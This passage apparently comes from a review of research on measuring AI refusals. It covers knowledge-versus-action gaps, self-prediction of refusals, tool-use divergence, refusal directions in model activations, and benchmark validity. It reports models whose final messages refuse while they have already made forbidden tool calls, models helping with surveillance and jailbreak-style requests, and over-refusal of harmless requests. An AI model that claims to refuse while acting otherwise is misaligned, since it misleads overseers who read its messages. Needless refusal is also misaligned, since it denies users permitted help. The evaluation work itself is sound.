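The difference between trafficking (95% confidence interval 1% to 8%) and surveillance (71% to 87%) is too large to be due to chance. The domain accounted for 36% of the variation between pairs, and the choice of model for only 15%. Results also differed widely within domains. In the labour scenarios, the models never assisted with exploiting migrants but assisted with 84.4% of requests to monitor workers.

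The last column is a joint rate, the share of all pairs in which the model both identified the harm and assisted. Bugaud concludes from the 4% that models which recognise trafficking almost never help with it. That is a claim about a conditional rate:

P(assists | identifies) = P(identifies and assists) / P(identifies)

If the models identified the harm in 90 of the 100 trafficking pairs, the conditional rate would be 4/90, or about 4%. If they identified it in only 10, the rate would be 40%. A count that low is possible even for a crime as notorious as trafficking, because a model that declined to discuss the subject at all would get a low score for identifying the harm. The surveillance result is less uncertain, because its conditional rate cannot be lower than the joint rate of 79%.

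The knowledge test was also easy, because the prompt told the model that the scenario contained a harm and asked what it was. The role play with the gun had the same weakness. A model that describes a harm when told to look for one may not notice it in a request for help, especially here, where the two versions used different wording and gave the user different roles. A fairer test would show the model the user's exact request for help and ask whether answering it could hurt anyone.

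A model can recognise a harm and still help with it without contradicting itself. Bugaud chose surveillance and scientific fraud partly as examples of conduct that people consider unethical but that carries no criminal penalty. Some of the surveillance, such as monitoring staff, is an ordinary part of business. A lawyer can list the privacy risks of an office camera system and still help a client install one. Part of the 79% may therefore reflect developers' decisions about what models should refuse, rather than a failure to act on knowledge. We also can't tell from this figure whether models that judge harm better assist with it less. That would require comparing judging and acting scores across many models.

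The model that scored the replies, Gemma 3 27B, was one of the five under test, so it also scored its own. Llama 3.3 70B, another of the five, scored 140 replies by the other models a second time, and agreement between the two judges on whether a reply assisted had a kappa of 0.90. But no person checked the scores, which Bugaud calls the most significant limitation. The assistance rate also depends on the threshold, falling from 85.7% to 56.7% for surveillance and from 14.7% to 1.7% for trafficking if only scores of 4 and 5 count as assistance.

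Bugaud repeated the test on five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which assisted much less often. Their average rate of assistance across the seven domains ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Bugaud interprets the results as showing that these models mostly recognised the harm and refused. If so, they acted on what they knew, and the paper is wrong to present this as the same gap between knowledge and action. Their recognition of the harm is also uncertain, because Bugaud's measure of it averaged only 9.1% across the five models. Bugaud tested them through GitHub Copilot, a programming product whose own instructions and filters may have caused some of the refusals.

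### Predicting a refusal

A researcher can also ask a model what it will do, much as Reis and colleagues stopped a film and asked girls how they would respond. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) gave four models 300 requests and two paraphrases of each. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil then sent the same request in a new conversation, so that the prediction could not influence the response, and classified the response.

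There are four possible outcomes:

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| It predicted a refusal | Hit | False alarm |
| It predicted an answer | Miss | Correct rejection |

These names come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people detect a faint sound or a blip on a radar screen. Here the "signal" is an upcoming refusal. The term "correct rejection" is a little confusing, because it means that the model answered the request, as it had predicted.

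The theory assumes that each request provides some amount of evidence that a refusal is coming. On average there is more evidence for requests that the model goes on to refuse, but the two groups overlap. The model predicts a refusal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from two rates:

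d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the hit rate, the share of refusals that the model predicted. F is the false alarm rate, the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means the model leans towards predicting refusals.

Suppose two models each refuse 100 requests and answer 100. The first predicts 90 of its refusals but also wrongly predicts that it will refuse 20 of the requests it answers, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.1 and a bias (c) of −0.2. The second predicts 98 of its refusals but wrongly predicts 47 others. Its d′ is also 2.1, but its c is −1.0. Both models are equally good at telling which requests they will refuse, but the first is right 85% of the time and the second only 75.5%, because the second predicts refusals too readily.

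Gondil found something similar in real models:

| Model | Correct predictions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama was about as sensitive as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it had the lowest accuracy because it so often predicted that it would refuse requests it then answered. Its predictions were correct for 98.9% of the requests it nearly always refused but only 68.7% of those it nearly always answered. Claude Sonnet 4 also erred mostly in this direction, with 60 false alarms and only three misses. GPT-5.2 made 45 false alarms and 55 misses. A company that uses such predictions to decide which requests a person should review would probably worry more about one kind of error than the other, and accuracy alone doesn't show how many of each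 a model makes.

In some cases, the models' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time when it gave its highest rating, which is below its overall accuracy.

All four models were less accurate near the boundary, at 55.6% to 78.8%, on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Nobody can predict variable behaviour perfectly, so lower accuracy there need not mean poor self-knowledge. If a model answers a request in two wordings out of three, a forecaster who knows only this will always predict an answer and be right 67% of the time. The two Claude models did better, at 75.0% to 78.8%, and GPT-5.2 was close, at 66.0% and 69.1%. Gondil also attributes the drop to uncertainty in the behaviour itself.

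The high overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the requests were easy to predict. Of the 300, Gondil designed 100 as safe or merely edgy, 100 as borderline, 50 as likely harmful and 50 as clearly harmful. The paper reports that models refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests and 57% of the likely harmful ones. Suppose that they answered everything safer and refused everything worse. An outsider who predicted an answer for the first 200 requests and a refusal for the other 100 would then be right about 93% of the time:

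(100 + 99.7 + 28.5 + 50) / 300 = 0.927

This is only a rough figure, since models refuse at different rates, but it is as high as Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and higher than that of GPT-5.2 or Llama. A model could therefore predict its refusals fairly well just from general knowledge of what AI models refuse. Having a second model predict the first one's refusals would be a good check. If the first model predicts them better, it has some information about itself that the second lacks.

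The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis includes partial refusals. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8% while Llama's barely changes, from 80.0% to 79.7%, so Llama ranks above GPT-5.2. This happens because GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline one thing and offer another, whereas Llama usually either refuses or complies. GPT-5.2 may have correctly predicted that it would decline, but the stricter rule counts a refusal that comes with an alternative as compliance. Evaluators who ask a model for a prediction should tell it which definition they will use. They should also have people code the difficult responses, which Gondil left to an automatic classifier.

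Even with these reservations, the models predicted their own behaviour much better than the practitioners in Bihar did with the diarrhoea case. One likely reason is that the models read the same words and only had to produce text, both when predicting and when acting. A practitioner answering a vignette does not have a worried father in front of him, as he might with a real patient. For a model, the nearest equivalent to seeing a real patient is a test in which it can do something other than write.

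### Refusing in words and acting through tools

The pilot by Nawal and colleagues found that training models to refuse in words carried over only partly to their tool calls. A different question is how often the words and the calls of an existing model disagree. Separate totals cannot answer it. Suppose that a model refuses in half of its runs and makes a forbidden tool call in half of them. These could be the same runs, in which case its refusals are worthless, or opposite halves, in which case every refusal is genuine. In general, if a is the share of runs with a refusal and b the share with a forbidden call, the share with both can lie anywhere between these limits:

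max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(a, b)

The evaluator therefore has to record both what the model says and what it does in each run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) did this for six models in simulated workplaces from six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Each workplace had four or five mock tools, such as one for looking up clinical data, and the researchers planted invented personal details in the tools' output. Most runs contained a harmful request, and the rest contained a legitimate one. The researchers also varied the model's standing instructions, which were neutral, encouraged tool use or reinforced safety. Under the safety instructions, the model had to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and explain itself if it could not comply. This produced 17,420 usable runs.

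A program compared every tool call with a list of forbidden actions and searched the model's final message for refusal phrases. A run counted as a "GAP" case if the model made a forbidden call but its final message contained a refusal phrase and none of the planted details. Under the safety instructions, 219 of about 4,500 runs with harmful requests (roughly 5%) were GAP cases, and all six models produced some. Most of the harmful requests also used known techniques for getting around safeguards, so the 5% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary users.

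The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative for someone who monitors a model by reading its messages, because it measures how often a refusal would mislead them. Under the safety instructions, this share ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 final messages but had made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79.3%).

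Cartagena and Teixeira describe these models as refusing in text and carrying out the forbidden action at the same time. Their scoring cannot establish the timing, because it covers only the final message, which comes after the last tool call. A model may have opened a patient's record, seen that it was confidential and then declined to pass it on. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it fits less well with the 167 of the 219 cases that involved a single forbidden call. It could still apply to those cases, because opening a record takes only one call.

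They also argue that the call itself is the violation, because a real query reaches the database as soon as the model sends it. This is convincing for a payment or a deletion, which a later apology does not undo, but weaker for a look-up whose result the model does not disclose. It would help to know whether the model refused before or after making the call. Making the call after refusing is a contradiction, but a model that refuses afterwards may have changed course when it saw the data.

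A model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is safe either. The definition also excludes the worst runs, in which the model makes a forbidden call and passes personal details to the user. Under the safety instructions, this happened in 1% of runs for Claude but in 19% to 33% for the other five models, far more often than the GAP cases.

Counting forbidden calls is a more direct measure of safety, but it favours models that seldom use tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of the runs with harmful requests, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But it called no tool at all in 74% of the runs. In runs with at least one tool call, every model, including Claude, avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than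 from better judgement about which calls to make.

That conclusion may be too harsh. A model that properly refuses a harmful request has no reason to call a tool, so excluding runs without calls also excludes its best behaviour. Harmless requests, like those in the pilot by Nawal and colleagues, would help distinguish refusal from a general reluctance to use tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the problem of order by taking the two measures in separate conversations. They wrote matched versions of each request, one for a chat without tools and others for a conversation with tools. They then measured the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call when the model had tools, which they call the conditioned divergence. It was highest for Qwen3-14B, which refused 75% of harmful requests in chat but made a forbidden call for 52%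 of those when it had tools.

The table shows results for five models under ordinary prompting, each tested on 384 harmful requests. The last column follows from the other rates in the paper.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call, if refused in chat | Forbidden call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
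| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

If chat refusals carried over perfectly to tool use, the third column would contain only zeros. The closer a model's last two columns are, the less informative those refusals are. They are fairly close for Qwen, so its chat refusals predict its tool calls poorly. Llama was less than half as likely to make a forbidden call for a request it refused in chat as for one it did not refuse. Chat tests therefore provide limited information about how a model acts with tools.

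Some of the divergence would probably appear even without tools, through regression to the mean, because the requests were selected for having been refused once and the model might not refuse all of them again. Sending each chat request twice would measure this effect. It cannot account for most of Qwen's result, because Qwen made forbidden calls for 54% of all the harmful requests but failed to refuse only 25% of them in chat.

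Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its apparent safety comes partly from using tools so little. As in the GAP benchmark, safety instructions reduced the divergence but didn't eliminate it. It fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

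Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts as well as the access to tools. The chat prompts did not mention tools, while the other prompts asked the model to use particular ones. The difference in behaviour could therefore come from having tools, the new wording or both.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, separated these influences better. They gave 11 models harmful requests with pictures, such as asking how to pick the pocket of someone in a photograph. The models answered with and without simple tools for zooming, reading text, labelling the image and running code. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with the tools for all 11 models, by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points (5.7 on average). The researchers also varied the prompt format independently of the tools on five commercial models. The tools raised the failure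 rate by about 4 points in either format, while changing the format raised it by at most half a point.

Takehi and colleagues scored written answers rather than forbidden tool calls, so their experiment shows that having tools can also weaken refusals in words. They suggest that the harmful request gets buried as tool results accumulate. They report that failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, but this correlation is weak evidence because a model that is going to refuse has little reason to keep calling tools. Their better evidence is that repeating the original request just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average.

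### Harm and refusal inside the model

A model could describe a harm correctly and still assist with it if it recognised harm and produced refusals by partly separate processes. Researchers can look for such processes in open models. As a language model reads a request, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. Researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

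harmfulness direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The further a request's activations lie along this direction, the more they resemble those of harmful requests. Researchers can find a refusal direction in the same way, by comparing requests the model refuses with requests it answers. They can also steer the model, which means adding a direction to its activations while it runs and observing how its behaviour changes.

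Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, applied these methods to three small models. They read the activations at the last word of the user's request and at the end of the fixed text that prompts the model to reply. At the last word of the request, the activations grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it refused usually resembled other harmless ones. One such refused request asked Llama 3 how to "sever" the user's employment with a company. At the end of the fixed text, the activations grouped requests by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

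This is only a correlation, so the researchers designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. They described a request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. A model that recognises harm must therefore answer with a word that usually signals agreement. When the researchers steered the model along the harmfulness direction, it began to answer "Certainly" about harmless requests, as if they were dangerous. When they steered it along the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No". The harmfulness direction seems to affect the model's judgement of harm, while the refusal direction seems to affect its tendency to produce words of refusal.

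Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also found that a model's ability to recognise and explain harm can be separated from its production of harmful answers. A model that scores well on judging harm may therefore still fail to refuse a harmful request.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) suggests how a model's moral judgements might become separated from its refusals. In OLMo-3, whose developer has released copies from many stages of training, the activations that distinguish moral from neutral material formed while the model was learning to predict text. Later training changed them only once and left them largely intact. The refusal direction mostly appeared during that later training. In the finished model, refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement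 drew on much more of what the model represented. The model could therefore be able to explain why a request is wrong but not refuse it, because the request doesn't trigger the narrow signal. But the causal evidence comes from this one model and 42 pairs of requests. In Llama, refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a similar explanation of why refusals in chat fail to carry over to tool use. In four of their five models, the refusal signal was weaker when the model had tools than in the matching chat. A weaker signal also predicted forbidden calls. In randomly chosen pairs of runs, one with a forbidden call and one without, the run with the forbidden call had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

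They then restored the signal to its level in the chat. If the weak signal fully explained the forbidden calls, this should have eliminated them, but only 13% disappeared in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. Gemma was the exception at 90%, although it had made few forbidden calls to begin with. When a forbidden call disappeared, the model usually called no tool at all rather than making a safe call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were forbidden. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses.

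All these results depend on how well a direction captures something as broad as harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues call their harm score the model's belief, but it measures only which group of requests the activations resemble. A detector built on it can fail on unfamiliar kinds of request. Zhao and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they present their result as proof that harm and refusal can be separate, not as a full account of how models represent either. Gupta and colleagues found that adding their refusal direction made Qwen and Llama refuse some harmless requests but had almost no effect on Mistral or Gemma at the same relative strength. One direction may therefore not describe refusal equally well in every model.

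None of these experiments examined the cases that Bugaud counted as gaps. For the surveillance requests, it is unknown whether the models recognised the harm and assisted anyway, or recognised it only when the prompt told them to look. A researcher could measure the harm signal while a model reads the request for help, after first checking that the signal responds to surveillance at all. A strong signal would then favour the first explanation and a weak one the second.

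## Whether a refusal score measures one thing

The result of a refusal test is usually one number, the share of harmful requests for which the model gave no harmful help. That number measures the strength of a single tendency only if the same tendency decides the outcome on every request, and if models pass by refusing rather than by being unable to help. The requests also have to be difficult enough to distinguish between models.

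HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 requests, shows how the first condition can fail. A quarter of its requests ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text, such as pages of a novel. Suppose one model passes 90% of the other requests but only 30% of the copyright ones, while a second model passes 75% of both kinds. Both score 75% overall. A company worried about weapons should prefer the first model and a publisher the second, but neither could tell that from the overall score.

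### Item response theory

A model may pass some requests more often than others simply because some are harder to refuse, so uneven results don't show that there are several tendencies. Item response theory, which testing agencies use for many large exams, separates the two explanations. It estimates a strength θ for each test-taker, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question. The basic version uses the S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted for propensities:

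P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here the test-takers are AI models and the questions are harmful requests. With discrimination a = 1, a model of strength 1 has a 73% chance of passing a request of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. With a = 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so a request with high discrimination separates stronger models from weaker ones more sharply.

If there is only one tendency, the model with more of it should be more likely to pass every request. Now suppose that one model reliably refuses to write malicious software but reproduces a novel on demand, and another does the reverse. No choice of difficulties can explain both. The statistical model needs a second strength for each AI model:

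P(pass) = σ(a₁ × (θ₁ − b₁) + a₂ × (θ₂ − b₂))

Extra strengths always help a statistical model fit the data it is trained on. Researchers therefore hide some of the responses, fit the statistical model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. A common measure of error is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model assigned to the response that occurred. Perfect prediction scores 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693.

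### An audit of HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) applied this method to HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. Four of its five datasets might plausibly measure a general tendency to refuse. On three of those four, the average pass rate across 81 models was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every request.

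This is a ceiling effect. With 100 requests and a true pass rate of 93%, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so the difference between scores of 92% and 94% could easily be chance. Such a test can still separate weaker models and show that a model refuses blunt requests. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation research, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that no fixed score marks the ceiling, because it depends on which models are being compared. They cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

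HarmBench had an average pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to study. Stewart and colleagues used 398 of its requests: 199 direct ones, 99 with a longer passage of context, and 100 about copyrighted text. Two judge models rated each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it the top mark. The researchers then hid a fifth of the responses, in five different ways, and averaged the results. The table's last column converts each error into the geometric average of the probabilities that the statistical model gave to the actual results.

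| Statistical model | Error (log-loss) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One tendency, basic version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One tendency, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two tendencies, with no labels for the requests | 0.287 | 75% |
| Three tendencies: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven tendencies, one per subject | 0.255 | 77% |

For comparison, predicting a 67% chance of passing every time would give an error of about 0.63.

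The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 makes the case for several tendencies look stronger than it is. A simpler one-tendency version, which gives every request the same discrimination, had an error of 0.330. The basic version contains this simpler one as a special case, so its much larger error is probably due to the difficulty of estimating it from so few models. The fairer comparison is with the best one-tendency version, which adds a minimum chance of passing for each request. The three-tendency version still had a lower error than this one in all five rounds.

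A version with three tendencies predicts about as well as one with seven, so we can't tell from the data how many there are. Stewart and colleagues prefer three because it is simpler, but they claim only that there is more than one.

Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The tendencies to pass direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but the tendency to pass copyright requests correlates with these two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised that text during training, so a model that never memorised it can pass without refusing.

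When the researchers left out the copyright requests, two tendencies still predicted better than one, but the error fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability by about one percentage point. A single score therefore seems a reasonable approximation for the direct and contextual requests alone, although two models with the same score may still differ somewhat in how they handle context.

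### Requests that favour one developer's models

A mathematics question about cricket scores may favour pupils who know cricket. To detect this, testers compare groups of pupils who are equally good at mathematics and see whether one group does better on that question. Psychologists call this difference differential item functioning.

Stewart and colleagues looked for it by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands of estimated refusal strength and compared the two developers only within each band. Suppose that in one band, 8 of 10 models from the first developer pass a request and 4 of 10 from the second do. The odds of passing are 8 to 2 and 4 to 6, so the odds ratio is (8 × 6) / (2 × 4) = 6. They then combined the three bands into one ratio for each request.

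With 398 requests, some ratios will be large by chance. The researchers simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme result in each set. They flagged a real request only if its result was more extreme than 95% of those recorded, which left 13 requests. When they instead matched models on their strength for the same kind of request (direct, contextual or copyright), they flagged only one.

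Matching models on the overall score can itself produce such flags. Suppose two models each average 70% on equal numbers of direct and copyright requests. One passes 90% of the direct requests and 50% of the copyright ones, and the other passes 70% of each. If we match the models on their averages, the second appears to have an unexplained advantage on copyright requests. If we match on copyright scores instead, that advantage disappears.

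The evidence does not show that developers' models differ only in this way. Stewart and colleagues warn that the narrower matching uses the same requests it is testing, so it can hide a real difference between developers. Their results with a looser cutoff support this caution. Chance alone should put about 20 of the 398 requests over that cutoff, but they found 94 when they matched on the overall score and 50 when they matched by kind of request.

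The flags also don't show which models are safer, because the method matches models on strength before comparing them. Closed models passed 77.6% of requests and open models passed 50.7%, but the strict cutoff flagged no requests in that comparison.

There are other reasons for caution. Models from one developer share training methods and data, so 21 of them provide less information than 21 unrelated models would. Every score includes the judges' errors, and a response with slight flaws fails under the strict pass mark. Stewart and colleagues tested HELM's version of HarmBench, not the original scoring, and the newest models in their sample date from November 2025.

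### Four tests of agent safety

A developer choosing a model for an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, may look at a single safety score. In their July 2026 audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 to find out whether the choice of score matters.

R-Judge is a knowledge test in which the model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The other three tests measure elicited behaviour. AgentHarm gives the model harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task it completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether the model follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in the data it reads. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparisons use R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent.

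Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that took all three tests, 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the model completed none of the harmful work. But it classified only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited ability, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe.

Early in the study, with seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off. Models that were better at recognising harmless records did worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

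Seven models are too few for a stable correlation. If we treat them as independent, a rough 95% interval around −0.64 runs from −0.94 to +0.22. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The result for all 18 models is also imprecise, with an interval from −0.45 to +0.48 by the same rough method. Leaving out one developer's models moved the correlation to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39, depending on the developer. The larger sample removes the evidence for a trade-off but doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated.

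A low correlation also does not show that either test is bad. Recognising a harmless record is different from declining a harmful task, much as knowing the rules of the road is different from parking well, so neither score is a substitute for the other. Someone who wants a model to review other agents' records can use the first score, and someone who wants a model to act can use the second.

R-Judge does have a problem of its own, which comes from how it turns verdicts into a score. Its headline figure is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

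F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results score lower than this, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

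AgentHarm agreed well with another measure of harmful compliance. Wang and colleagues sent the models 50 forbidden requests in three formats known to weaken refusals. After they adjusted for the models' scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the two safety measures correlated at +0.72 across 19 models. When they used only one of the formats, half the models they tested refused every request, and the correlation was +0.50. A ceiling effect like this can make two tests appear to agree less than they do.

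The correlation of +0.72 is encouraging because one test measures completed tasks and the other measures written answers, but it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Some of the agreement could also come from both tests using OpenAI models as judges, although the result barely changed when the researchers tried other judges. The comparison leaves out models that could not run AgentHarm's tools.

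### What 56 benchmarks have in common

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure and checked whether those in the same group rank the models similarly. This approach adapts the multitrait-multimethod matrix that researchers used for role plays of refusing alcohol. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model scored barely higher than the middle one, and four whose results depended too much on answer format.

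Tests of reasoning mostly agreed with one another, but tests of refusal often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of refusal tests ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders.

One reason refusal benchmarks can disagree is that their formats differ. In some, the model writes a reply and a judge model rates it, while others are multiple-choice. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests with written replies. Across tests of refusal, reasoning and comprehension, Desai and colleagues separately estimated how much a shared subject and a shared format increase agreement between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.138 for subject and 0.275 for format. When they classified formats only by whether a judge model was used, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and a shared subject no longer increased agreement.

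A multiple-choice test of refusal is close to a knowledge test, while a test with written replies elicits the behaviour itself. Averaging the two scores combines a model's knowledge about refusing with its actual behaviour.

Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement as proof that the refusal tests are badly made, because a safety concept may have several parts that vary independently. They compare this with the Apgar score for assessing newborn babies, which is useful even though the five signs it adds up need not go together. A refusal score could work the same way, but somebody would have to choose the weights deliberately. HarmBench, by contrast, gives copyright a quarter of the weight because a quarter of its requests happen to concern copyright.

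### Harmless requests as a control

A model that refuses everything would get full marks on any test that contains only harmful requests. Testers therefore need harmless requests too, preferably ones that resemble the harmful ones. XSTest, a benchmark built for this purpose, pairs unsafe requests with safe ones of similar structure. Llama 2 refused a safe request about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and explained that it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

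Even two rates can mislead. The table shows four imaginary models that each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful help given | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests answered well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Helps with everything | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Writes nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 2 | 3 | 92 |

The model that refuses everything looks best on the first column alone. The second column shows that it over-refuses, but the model that writes nonsense has a perfect record on both columns, with no harmful compliance and no over-refusal. Only the third column shows that the nonsense-writing model is useless.

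In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, whose harmless requests look superficially risky:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
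| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused far more harmless requests than Qwen and also gave far more unsafe answers. A model's refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether it is safe or dangerous.

Al Hasan and Biswas describe the two errors as effectively unrelated, because they correlate at only −0.032 across the 21 models. Desai and colleagues instead found that models that score well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal.

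Much of the conflict comes from a single model, Airavata. Without it, the rates that Al Hasan and Biswas publish for OR-Bench give a correlation of about −0.40. Correlating ranks, as Desai and colleagues did, gives about −0.3 even with Airavata included. With around 20 models, neither figure is precise, but both fit a moderate trade-off with striking exceptions better than they fit complete independence. The two studies also used different models and tests, so their results need not match exactly.

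One would expect a trade-off if models differ mainly in how much suspicion it takes to make them refuse, which signal detection theory calls a difference in threshold. A model with better sensitivity, meaning it is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, can still do well on both, as Qwen seems to on this test. A single refusal rate depends on both threshold and sensitivity, so a tester needs the refusal rates for both kinds of request to separate them.

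Over-refusal may not be one thing either. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but only 1.56% in XSTest. The two judge models did measure over-refusal consistently, with rates that correlated at 0.990 across models and benchmarks, but their rates for harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356.

### The figures that developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the results of their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reports both kinds of error. For harmful requests, it gives a "harmless response rate", which is broader than a refusal rate because a reply can also be harmless when the model offers a safe alternative or doesn't know the answer.

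Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high harmless response rates and over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the newer model also rarely over-refused. Its harmless response rate for single requests was slightly lower than that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A single average across these subjects could have stayed the same while the model became safer on one and less safe on another.

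Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards in its products. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless security tasks and with dual-use ones, which could serve defence or attack. It also refused malicious requests least often. A higher threshold for refusing would produce this pattern. Seen separately, the two results would suggest opposite conclusions about whether the model had improved.

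Safeguards outside the model can also block a request. Anthropic's November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes two products that run on the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology than Mythos, which is open to approved organisations. The underlying model's refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how often a Fable user's requests will fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, acknowledges that Fable's separate classifiers would continue to block some benign uses.

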